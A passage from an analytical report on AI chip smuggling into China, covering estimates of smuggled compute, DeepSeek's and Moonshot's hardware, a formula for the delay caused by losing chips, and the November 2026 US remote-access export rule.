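| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
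| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 480,000 | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

The 103,000 figure is Epoch's conversion of the CNAS estimate, which assumed that about a third of the chips were A100s. ChinaTalk counted them all as H100s. For 2025, Epoch and ChinaTalk differ partly because Epoch estimated more chips (280,000 against 216,000) and partly because it assumed that more of them were Blackwells.

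All three intervals overlap, but this is weaker support than it would be if the estimates were independent. ChinaTalk built on CNAS's work, and Epoch modelled its resale estimate on it, so a mistake by CNAS could affect all three. The estimates can also change a lot with new evidence. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose by 30%, from 240,000 H100e, after the Supermicro charges became public.

### What share of China's compute is smuggled

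Epoch's median estimate implies that smuggled chips make up about a third of AI computing power in China. ChinaTalk's figures imply 16%, mainly because ChinaTalk also counts chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries in the total.

| Source of compute | H100e (ChinaTalk) | Share of total | Share without rented chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 16% | 25% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% | 25% |
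| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 32% | 50% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% | – |

Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's smuggled share rises to 25%. Most of the remaining difference comes from Epoch's larger estimate of smuggling. If Epoch's 660,000 replaces ChinaTalk's 452,000, smuggled chips make up 33% of the computing power inside China and 22% of the total including rentals.

Smuggled chips' share of the hardware inside China is the better measure of the effect of border enforcement, but an estimate of what Chinese laboratories can build should also count rented chips, because they are mostly modern and have generally been lawful to use. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. ChinaTalk's figures give 52%, but the two estimates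 are not fully independent, because Grunewald co-wrote the CNAS estimate that ChinaTalk used.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This isn't very convincing, because the heavy traffic in training runs between chips in the same data centre, and the customer in China only has to send instructions and collect results. A reader commenting on the article made a similar objection and suggested that China's limits on exporting user data are a bigger obstacle.

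ChinaTalk's estimate of the total is better supported than its estimate of the smuggled share. A second ChinaTalk writer separately estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve its models, and also reached about 2.8 million H100e. This can't confirm the number of smuggled chips, because the total would be the same if ChinaTalk had undercounted smuggling by 200,000 H100e and overcounted rentals by the same amount.

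These shares are also based on peak speed, which undervalues the H20. By that measure, China's 1.5 million lawfully bought H20s have only a third of the computing power in Epoch's smuggling estimate, but their combined memory bandwidth is about 6 billion gigabytes a second. If the 466,000 chips in Epoch's estimate average 5,000 gigabytes a second each, their combined bandwidth is about 2.3 billion gigabytes a second. For inference that depends on memory bandwidth, China therefore got well over twice as much capacity from lawful H20s as from smuggled chips.

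### The missing Malaysian exports

Customs data provide a check on smuggling estimates without relying on detected cases. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch, September 2026) compares the two countries' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

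Smuggling could explain this pattern. Smugglers have good reason to disguise servers leaving Malaysia, which in July 2025 began requiring permits and 30 days' notice for exports of high-performance American AI chips (Bloomberg Government, *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling*, 2025). Declaring the servers correctly in China is less risky because Chinese customs officers do not enforce American export rules.

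There are innocent explanations too. Import figures usually include freight and insurance while export figures do not, but that normally adds only a few per cent. Indirect shipping could explain more of the difference. If a server goes from Malaysia to China through Hong Kong, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Malaysia. The server category also includes ordinary machines without AI chips.

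If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of smuggled AI servers, it would represent 71,000 to 94,000 chips at the import prices Megaspeed paid. That is about 94,000 H100e if all were H100s or H200s, and up to 178,000 H100e if all were B200s. Malaysia alone could then account for 14% to 27% of Epoch's median, which is plausible for one major route. These figures would be lower if importers declared grey-market prices. The comparison makes a total far below 290,000 harder to believe, but it does little to narrow the upper end, because it leaves out other countries and any servers that importers also disguised in China.

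Seizures are tiny by comparison. In October 2026 Malaysia announced that it had intercepted $12.2 million worth of servers declared as electrical components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). This is 0.4% of the gap for the previous two years, though it roughly equals the combined value of all 50 diverted shipments that C4ADS traced.

### Did Epoch count some chips twice?

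Epoch treated Company-1 and Megaspeed as different companies, partly because press reports named Nvidia and the server maker Aivres as Megaspeed's suppliers. The U.S. Department of Justice has since linked Megaspeed to the Supermicro scheme, so Epoch could have counted some chips twice, in the two largest entries on its list.

The overlap is probably small, because the two figures come from different records. The Supermicro figure covers Company-1's purchases, and the Megaspeed figure is the gap between Megaspeed's recorded imports and Nvidia's count. A server would be in both only if Company-1 had bought it and Megaspeed had then imported it under its own name, which would have defeated the purpose of using a front company.

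Even complete overlap would not lower the combined estimate much. Removing Megaspeed from the rough calculation lowers the diversion estimate by 29% but leaves the resale estimate unchanged, since the resale estimate doesn't use the Megaspeed figure. The combined median would fall from 660,000 to between 550,000 and 580,000, depending on the exact weights.

It is less certain that Megaspeed's 50,000 chips were missing at all. If Nvidia's count left out the 17,544 chips that arrived in November 2025, after its ban, those chips explain about a third of the gap. Nvidia also says the missing hardware was in warehouses. To account for this uncertainty, Epoch allowed for the possibility that none of the chips reached China.

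### What 660,000 H100-equivalents could train

A training run of 10^26 operations is a useful yardstick. It is about 2.6 times the size of Meta's largest Llama 3 run. An H100 has a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations a second, and 100 days contain 8.64 million seconds. At 40% utilisation, the number of H100s needed is

10^26 / (989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000

Epoch's median is equal to about 22 clusters of this size. Its lower bound would provide about 10, and its upper bound about 55.

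A run of this size is enough to train a very capable model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (Anthropic, December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations for training. A Chinese laboratory able to train as efficiently could therefore match such a model's training compute with less than a twentieth of the smuggled stock.

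But a laboratory needs far more compute than its final training run uses. It also uses compute to run experiments, train models that fail, generate training data and serve customers. Kaplan attributes most recent gains in capability to better algorithms, but finding those takes many experiments, and he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

The figure of 22 clusters also holds only if smuggled chips work as well as Meta's, since H100e counts only peak speed. If utilisation were 30% and the machines were out of service 15% of the time, the same chips would do the work of about 14 clusters. Some of the chips will also have burned out since they arrived, and ChinaTalk notes that its own count does not allow for this.

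### Many owners, many small clusters

No single company owns all the smuggled chips. The next table divides Epoch's median estimate equally among different numbers of owners and shows how long each owner would take to perform 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation.

| Number of owners | H100e per owner | Time for one run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66,000 | 6 weeks |
| 100 | 6,600 | 15 months |
| 1,000 | 660 | 12 years |

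If the smuggled chips in China were split among ten owners, each could train a large model several times a year, but the same chips split among a thousand owners would leave each with too few to train one in a useful time.

The real distribution is certainly unequal. At the low end, the universities and institutes that C4ADS identified bought 56 chips between them. In the middle, a Chinese maker of electrical appliances ordered 2,400 H100s through a broker for $120 million, an order so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation. With those chips, the company would need more than three years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. The data centre in Guizhou that Lin Qian described to Caijing has about 6,300 H100e, enough to finish the same run in about 15 months.

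The number of buyers who shared the Supermicro servers is not public, but it matters more for frontier training than whether the total is 500,000 or 800,000 H100e. A single buyer with 60,000 H100e would be a serious competitor in model training, while 200 buyers with 300 each would mostly run or adapt models that others had built.

Counting owners can make the supply look more scattered than it is, because a single customer, such as the internet company that rents Lin's data centre, could rent from several owners. It couldn't easily join the sites into one training cluster, because the links between distant sites are far slower than those within a building. But it could run a separate experiment at each site, or use them all for inference.

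Running inference on smuggled chips can also help training indirectly. A company that moves its customers' requests to rented servers with smuggled chips can keep its lawfully bought H800s together for training. This helps only to the extent that the company's inference had been taking up chips suitable for training.

### Nvidia's "drop in the bucket"

Nvidia's public position has changed. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion and pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he did believe people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (Caro, 2026, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*). Nvidia now mainly disputes the scale of smuggling. When B300s were found in China Telecom's network, it called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" (Tom's Hardware,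 *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*).

Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 3% of the global stock of AI chips at the end of 2025, and its upper bound is 8%. Smuggled chips are also a small part of Nvidia's overall business.

The world total is a poor basis for judging export controls, however, because the controls are meant to limit what China has. According to Epoch AI, China has only about 10% of the AI compute that companies have installed since 2022, even counting the chips it makes itself, so an amount that is small for the world can be large for China. Epoch also notes that xAI, a leading American lab, had about as much compute at the end of 2025 as smugglers had brought into China. Nvidia has a commercial interest in comparing smuggled chips with the world total, since evidence of large-scale smuggling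 strengthens the case for stricter rules on its sales.

Nvidia's argument may have become stronger during 2026 because its production has grown so fast. Its output for the year is equivalent to about 23 million H100s. To keep smuggled chips at 3% of that output, smugglers would have had to bring in the equivalent of about 690,000 H100s in one year, more than Epoch's median estimate for everything they had smuggled before.

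## What DeepSeek and Moonshot achieved with restricted supply

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI come up in almost every argument about whether a chip shortage holds back Chinese AI. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, became famous in early 2025 for training a strong model on relatively few chips. Moonshot, based in Beijing, makes the Kimi models, the best of which is only a few months behind the best American ones. American officials accuse both companies of using Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips.

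### How DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips

In late 2024 DeepSeek trained its V3 language model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, and the main stage lasted less than two months, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the training would have cost $5.576 million.

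This sum, which people often quote as the cost of the model, leaves out all the earlier research and experiments. It also excludes the price of the cluster, whose 2,048 chips would cost more than $60 million at $30,000 each.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so at six operations per active parameter the main stage took roughly

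6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 = 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek reported training V3 with less than a tenth of the chip-hours Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model, yet V3 outperformed the other open models of its time. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) compares DeepSeek's figures with standard formulas for the computing needed to train a model. The formulas predict about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported, so the claim is believable and V3 took about as much computing as is usual for a model of its size.

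DeepSeek's H800s each performed about 340 trillion operations a second, compared with about 396 trillion for Meta's H100s. But DeepSeek did most of its arithmetic in the faster 8-bit format, and it achieved only about 17% of the chip's peak 8-bit speed.

#### Design choices for slow links

DeepSeek spread V3's experts over groups of 64 chips in eight servers. Each token had to travel to the chips that held its eight chosen experts, and the results had to travel back. These transfers took about as long as the calculation, so chips that finished one before starting the other would have spent about half their time waiting.

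DeepSeek's engineers wrote a schedule called DualPipe, in which a chip exchanges data for one piece of work while it calculates another. They report that nearly all of the communication took place during calculation. However, they had to set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to move data, leaving fewer for calculation.

DeepSeek also reduced the traffic between servers, where each chip could send only 50 gigabytes a second, compared with 160 inside a server. It sent each token to at most four servers, although the token's eight experts could otherwise have been spread across eight. The token crossed the slower network once for each server, and the faster links inside the server then carried it to the right chips.

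The 8-bit format halved the memory needed for many of the numbers. It also introduced errors, because the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products. In one test the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's software therefore moved the running totals to more precise circuits after every 128 numbers. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error in 16-bit training.

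Export controls were only part of the reason DeepSeek invented these methods. Nvidia had slowed the H800's links inside a server, but the network between servers was as fast as in many H100 clusters. DualPipe and the four-server limit would therefore have been useful to an American company too. DeepSeek's memory savings fit the H800 best, because they let it avoid dividing each layer among the chips in a server, a method that depends heavily on the slowed links.

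V3 is also poor evidence about smuggling, because Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China when the chips were new. It does show that the first American export rule still let China buy a very useful training chip.

### The claims that DeepSeek used Blackwells

In December 2025, The Information reported in *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand smuggled Blackwells, citing six people with knowledge of the matter. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarises the alleged scheme: the chips went first to data centres in countries where they were legal, server companies inspected them there, and smugglers then took the machines apart and shipped the pieces to China.

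Nvidia said it had seen no evidence for this and called the idea "farfetched". Three months later, American prosecutors in the Supermicro case described a scheme at least as elaborate, which used thousands of replica servers to fool inspectors.

Several thousand Blackwells would make a substantial training cluster. At 40% utilisation, 3,000 B200s could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in about two weeks and complete a run ten times as large in less than five months.

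In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. In Deccan Herald's version of the same story, the official also said the model probably relied on distillation, which means training on the outputs of a stronger model. Arab News reported that Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond.

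All these sources were anonymous, and the official may have relied on some of the same people as the journalists. The two reports together are therefore not much stronger evidence than either alone.

Better evidence appeared on 12 November 2026 in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Will DePue examined the published parameters of ten models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. Before training starts, software sets a model's parameters to random numbers. Different kinds of chip can produce different numbers from the same seed, and traces of those numbers survive in the finished model.

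DePue searched for the hardware and settings that would reproduce those traces. Six models released since April 2026, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, matched Blackwell chips, while an earlier model from each company matched the older Hopper generation. He confirmed the match on real Blackwell chips for V4-Flash and K3.

Anyone with the published parameters and suitable chips can try to repeat this test, which is a big advantage over anonymous testimony. But the method identifies only the kind of chip that generated the initial numbers. A company could generate them on one machine and train the model on others, although it would have little reason to. The traces also can't show how many chips the company used, who owned them or which country they were in. DeepSeek might have smuggled its Blackwells into Inner Mongolia or rented them abroad.

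Other evidence suggests that DeepSeek is far short of the chips it needs. Shan and Patel write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026) that the company "cannot buy the compute it needs". At the end of September 2026, DeepSeek released versions of its main software tools for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Shan and Patel expect it to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028. It reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, on Ascends, even though its attempt to train R2 on them failed (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). DeepSeek would have less reason to move to Ascends if it had plenty of Blackwells, though Chinese government pressure to use domestic chips may also explain the move.

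### Where Moonshot gets its chips

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek-V3, and it beat the leading American models of the time on some tests. Within a week, the White House accused the company of building the model with restricted chips.

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Moonshot had acquired GB300 servers and also used GB300s in Thailand, probably for training. He also accused it of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale and switching access methods to avoid detection. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

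Kratsios published no evidence for the hardware claim, but DePue's later analysis supports the part about Blackwells. The chips in Thailand and the acquired servers raise different legal issues, because renting such chips abroad was still generally lawful.

The most specific evidence about Moonshot's hardware comes from financing documents that Bloomberg obtained. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moonshot agreed in August 2026 to rent 32 Supermicro servers with B300s in Qingyang, a city in western China. The rent was 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), or about $2 million per server.

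The owner, Lingmeixin, describes itself on its website as a distributor of DJI drones. It had bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, partly with a 200 million yuan bank loan secured on the servers and the Moonshot contract. The documents do not show how the drinks company got them.

Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with Lingmeixin. Moonshot stopped appearing in the records after Bloomberg asked for comment. Nvidia and Supermicro say they do not do business with the companies involved.

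Even if the documents are accurate, they do not explain how Moonshot trained K3, because the company released the model the month before it signed the contract. The 32 servers hold 256 chips, or about 600 H100e, which would take about 13 years to perform 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation. Moonshot more likely wanted them to serve users or run experiments.

B300 servers would be very good for serving K3. Stored at four bits per parameter, the model takes up 1,400 gigabytes. One B300 server has about 2,300 gigabytes of memory and can hold the whole model, while holding it on H100s would take three servers.

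Bloomberg estimates that the rent was 4.5 times the American rate. Sellers in Shenzhen were asking a similar multiple of the American price for in-stock B300 servers that autumn.

Moonshot has also looked for chips elsewhere. Chen (2026), *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, reports that in July the company was seeking more Blackwells for K4, a much larger model. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that it arranged a $150 million deal to use Blackwells in Indonesia, but dropped it in November when the United States announced its rule on remote access. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that it also asked about capacity in Europe, mainly for inference. The Indonesian deal was worth more than twice as much as the one in Qingyang, so smuggled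 servers may have been the smaller part of Moonshot's plans.

### How far behind the best Chinese models are

In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to calculate that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, while a closed model stays on its owner's servers.

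Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many benchmarks. In cybersecurity the lag was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber" (October 2026).

*How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on material that resembles a public test, deliberately or not, so private tests probably better predict how a model will do on unfamiliar work. A lag of three months is therefore near the low end of the plausible range.

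These figures also compare only models that the public can use. American companies have stronger unreleased models, and a Chinese company may too. The lag between the best models in each country could be longer or shorter than the lag between released ones.

### What a short lag says about the controls

A test of the export controls would compare what Chinese companies achieved with what they would have achieved if they could have bought any chips they wanted. Without the controls, they might have matched or overtaken American companies, so a lag of a few months does not prove that the controls failed.

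In Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, further than Kimi K3.1 Pro. No export rule limits the chips Amazon can use in the United States, so access to chips is not the only thing that determines how good a company's models are.

Even if the controls failed, smuggling may not be the reason. Chinese companies lawfully bought large numbers of H800s and about 1.5 million H20s, and after each new rule they could keep using the chips they had stockpiled. To the extent that these chips explain the short lag, the fault was in the limits the United States chose and the time it took to change them, which better border inspections would not have fixed.

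Chips rented abroad are another explanation. ChinaTalk estimates that they provided more than a third of the compute available to Chinese companies, over twice as much as smuggled chips. Most of this renting was lawful until November 2026, so it too reflects what the rules allowed more than how well anyone enforced them.

Better algorithms are harder to restrict with export rules. DeepSeek got more from each computing operation than Meta did, and it published many of its methods, so other Chinese companies could use them without buying more chips.

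Distillation can also save a lot of compute. DeepSeek openly used it to train V3 on reasoning examples from its own R1 series. The final stage of V3's training, which included this step, took 5,000 chip-hours, or 0.2% of the total. That figure excludes the compute used to develop R1, and a company that distils a competitor's model likewise doesn't have to supply the compute used to develop it. If Moonshot did distil Fable, as Kratsios alleges, K3's scores partly reflect American compute.

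Distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, so it can keep a company close behind the leader but does much less to help it get ahead. If American companies found a way to block distillation, a short lag that depends on it could lengthen quickly.

Four Chinese developers seem to have moved to Blackwells in 2026, which suggests that the newest chips matter to them. They would hardly pay several times the normal price, or risk American sanctions, for hardware that made no difference. A rough calculation can help estimate how much difference the chips made.

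### From lost chips to months of delay

Suppose that a model's level depends on the compute used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, and that efficiency grows by a constant factor each year. A company with less compute than its competitor can reach the same level later, when better methods have made up for the missing chips. If the competitor has r times as much compute and efficiency grows g-fold a year, the wait of d years satisfies g^d = r, so

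delay in years = ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly efficiency gain)

Ho and colleagues, in "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" (December 2025), put the gain at about sixfold a year. A company that loses a third of its compute has two thirds left, so the ratio is 1.5 and the delay is

ln(1.5) / ln(6) = 0.23 years, or 2.7 months

The gain is uncertain, so the table also shows a slower and a faster rate.

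| Share of compute lost | Compute ratio | Delay at 3-fold a year | Delay at 6-fold a year | Delay at 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.5 | 4.4 months | 2.7 months | 2.1 months |
| Half | 2 | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 3.6 months |
| Nine tenths | 10 | 25 months | 15 months | 12 months |

Smuggled chips make up about a third of the compute inside China, by Epoch's median estimate. If they all vanished and every company lost the same share, the best Chinese models would arrive about 2.7 months later. Including chips rented abroad in the total lowers the smuggled share to 22% and the delay to 1.7 months.

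Two or three months is short compared with the lifespan of most technologies, but it would nearly double a three-month lag.

The loss would also be uneven. A company that trained mainly on smuggled Blackwells could lose nine tenths of its compute and be set back more than a year. If a company were rich enough to outbid others for the remaining chips, it might lose nothing, but smaller firms would go without.

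#### Checking the formula against real models

DeepSeek-V3 used about a twelfth of the compute of Llama 3's largest model, so the formula predicts that DeepSeek would take about 16 months to catch up. But DeepSeek released V3 only five months after Meta released that model. The formula assumes that everyone has equally good methods at any given time, and DeepSeek's were evidently better than Meta's.

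The current lag is also shorter than the formula suggests. China has about 10% of the AI compute installed since 2022. If its best company had a tenth as much as its American competitor, the formula would put its models about 15 months behind, but the actual lag is three to ten months. Distillation and borrowed methods probably explain part of the difference. American companies may also not use most of their compute to train the models they release, as the modest training runs behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models suggest.

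So the formula is a fair guide to the effect of changing chip supply alone, but a poor guide to the total gap between two companies.

#### Finding better algorithms also takes compute

A serious objection to the formula is that it treats efficiency as something that improves by itself. Researchers have to find better methods, and they need chips to test them. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure excluded the cost of this kind of work.

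If a shortage of chips slows research, the delay grows with time instead of staying fixed. Take a company whose shortage cuts its yearly efficiency gain from sixfold to threefold, and suppose that it can't learn anything from its competitors. Each year it falls behind by a further

1 − ln(3) / ln(6) = 0.39 years, or 4.6 months

An initial delay of 2.7 months would grow to about a year after two years.

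That example is too pessimistic for now, because Chinese companies can learn a lot from published papers, each other's open models and distillation. The objection is stronger for discoveries that American companies keep secret. If those become a larger share of progress, Chinese companies will have to make more of them on their own, and a lack of chips for experiments will hold them back more than the table suggests.

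### Fewer chips mean fewer users and agents

A company needs to train a model only once, but it needs chips to run the model for as long as people use it. The number of users it can serve at once is roughly proportional to the number of chips, so halving the chips roughly halves that number.

Each H800 generating answers in DeepSeek's own service produced an average of 1,850 tokens a second, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). These chips worked in groups of 144, and separate groups of 32 processed users' prompts.

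If an AI agent, a model that carries out a long task by itself, writes 50 tokens a second, one such chip can support 37 agents and 10,000 chips can support 370,000. If the company loses a third of those chips, it can run about 247,000 agents, and if it loses nine tenths, it can run 37,000. It would need additional chips to process what the agents read.

Better software will later let the same chips serve more users, just as it helps with training. But a competitor with ten times as many chips can use similar software and still run ten times as many agents.

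Kimi K3's launch shows that a company can build a strong model without having the capacity to serve everyone who wants to use it. K3 was strong enough to alarm American officials, but within days Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports the company's statement that demand had nearly reached the limits of its capacity over the previous 48 hours. Many users also found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models. A sudden rush of customers can overload any company, so this does not prove that export controls caused the shortage, but they did make it harder and more expensive for Moonshot to add chips.

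A company that loses chips can also keep its training on schedule by serving fewer users. Suppose it has 30,000 chips and uses half for training and half for inference. If it loses 10,000 but keeps all 15,000 training chips, it has 5,000 left for inference and can serve only a third as many users. Its next model would still arrive on time, so an observer who looked only at benchmarks would conclude that the loss had no effect.

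Smuggled chips have therefore advanced China's best models by perhaps two or three months, but they provide up to a third of the computing capacity in China for running those models, or somewhat less where memory bandwidth is the limit.

Open weights weaken the limit on use outside China. Moonshot planned to publish K3's parameters within two weeks of the launch, after which an American or European data centre could run the model on its own chips. That helps K3 spread, but it doesn't give Moonshot any chips to serve its customers or Chinese companies any extra capacity at home.

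The distinction between level and use may also blur. AI agents already do a growing share of the research at leading companies, so a company that can run only a third as many of them will test fewer ideas. A shortage of inference chips would slow the search for better algorithms, and the company's best models would fall further behind each year.

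## Enforcement in 2026: the remote-access rule and location checks

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could use Nvidia's best chips without smuggling them, by renting them in Malaysia or Thailand and logging in from Beijing. That month the United States closed much of this route. Congress is also considering a bill that would require a way to verify roughly where chips are.

### Why renting was lawful

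Export controls apply when goods, software or technical knowledge cross a border or change hands. When a customer in Beijing runs a job on a server in Malaysia, the chip stays in Malaysia. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the exclusion of remote use to a January 2009 BIS opinion that the export rules do not cover supplying computing capacity over a network. BIS reaffirmed that opinion in 2014, years before the first large language models were trained.

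Since November 2023, buying advanced chips has required a licence if the buyer's headquarters are in China, even if the buyer is a subsidiary elsewhere. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this still applied (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026). The Singapore office of a Chinese company therefore could not buy an H200 without a licence, but it could rent one from a Singaporean company.

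Renters got new hardware with the manufacturer's support at close to the normal price. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies rented about 1 million H100e abroad, more than twice what smugglers had brought in. Washington became more concerned after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that by August 2026 a US agency was mapping how Chinese firms rented chips overseas.

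### What the new rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its remote-access rule on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying they had never before seen BIS issue a rule it had not written.

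The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) regulates the supply of chips rather than the rental contract. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre outside the United States that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The bureau will decide applications case by case, so the rule does not ban such rentals outright.

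The rule also covers chips that have already left the factory. If a data centre later takes on large Chinese customers, its owner or operator needs a licence. Centres that already had such customers must obtain one by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for an operator that plans to buy more Nvidia chips, but weaker for one that already has all it needs.

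A volume is significant if it exceeds 12 million points of total processing performance, the score that BIS uses for single chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

or between 300 and 330 B200s. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the limit rules out frontier training. Smaller projects are still possible. The same chips could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in about five months, and they could serve many thousands of users.

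The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of centres that operators have linked to work as one. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, expects companies to use the public comment period, which ends on 19 January 2027, to question both the size of the limit and the method for adding sites together.

A second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS says these countries have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement also applies to transfers within each country, so a chip owner in Malaysia generally needs a licence to sell its chips to another buyer there. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter export controls.

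#### The exemptions

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need the licence for the five countries, as long as the supplier files the required reports. Amazon and Microsoft can therefore keep building data centres in Malaysia without a licence, while a local competitor has to apply for one.

The limit on Chinese customers does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for users, because BIS considers them less of a threat. This matters to companies like ByteDance, which runs some of the world's largest recommender systems. But the same chips can run language models, so an operator relying on the exemption has to know who its customer is and what the customer uses the chips for.

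*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that a Chinese company can still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad, which leaves another gap in the controls. No chip leaves the country, so there is no export to license. The Remote Access Security Act, which the paper lists among pending legislation, would give BIS power to regulate remote access.

The rule also includes comments on whether earlier rentals were legal, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable. Data centre owners can cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions in their defence. Even so, Nvidia has warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026).

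### The first effects

Within ten days, sellers were offering thousands of B300s. Stan reports that Jack Duhamel, president of the computing marketplace GPU Mart, told CNBC the rule had directly caused the surge. Two other people said the chips had been meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies. Data centres in Asia were also looking for American customers for their spare capacity, and rents had dipped.

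Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, presumably the four named in the rule. Nanos and colleagues cite the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz for this, and add that Dell and Supermicro have told customers there that they cannot ship servers already on order. Banks have paused loans for related projects. If the halt covers every customer, it goes further than the rule, which lets American companies receive chips without a licence.

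The research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). A delayed contract may still go ahead once BIS grants a licence, so the permanent loss could be much smaller.

Little of this will hurt Nvidia soon. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said on 17 November that she expected results to stay strong because demand far exceeded supply. Chips that don't go to Malaysia will go to other buyers. This fits the rule's purpose, which is to change who uses the chips rather than how many Nvidia sells.

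### The route through Europe

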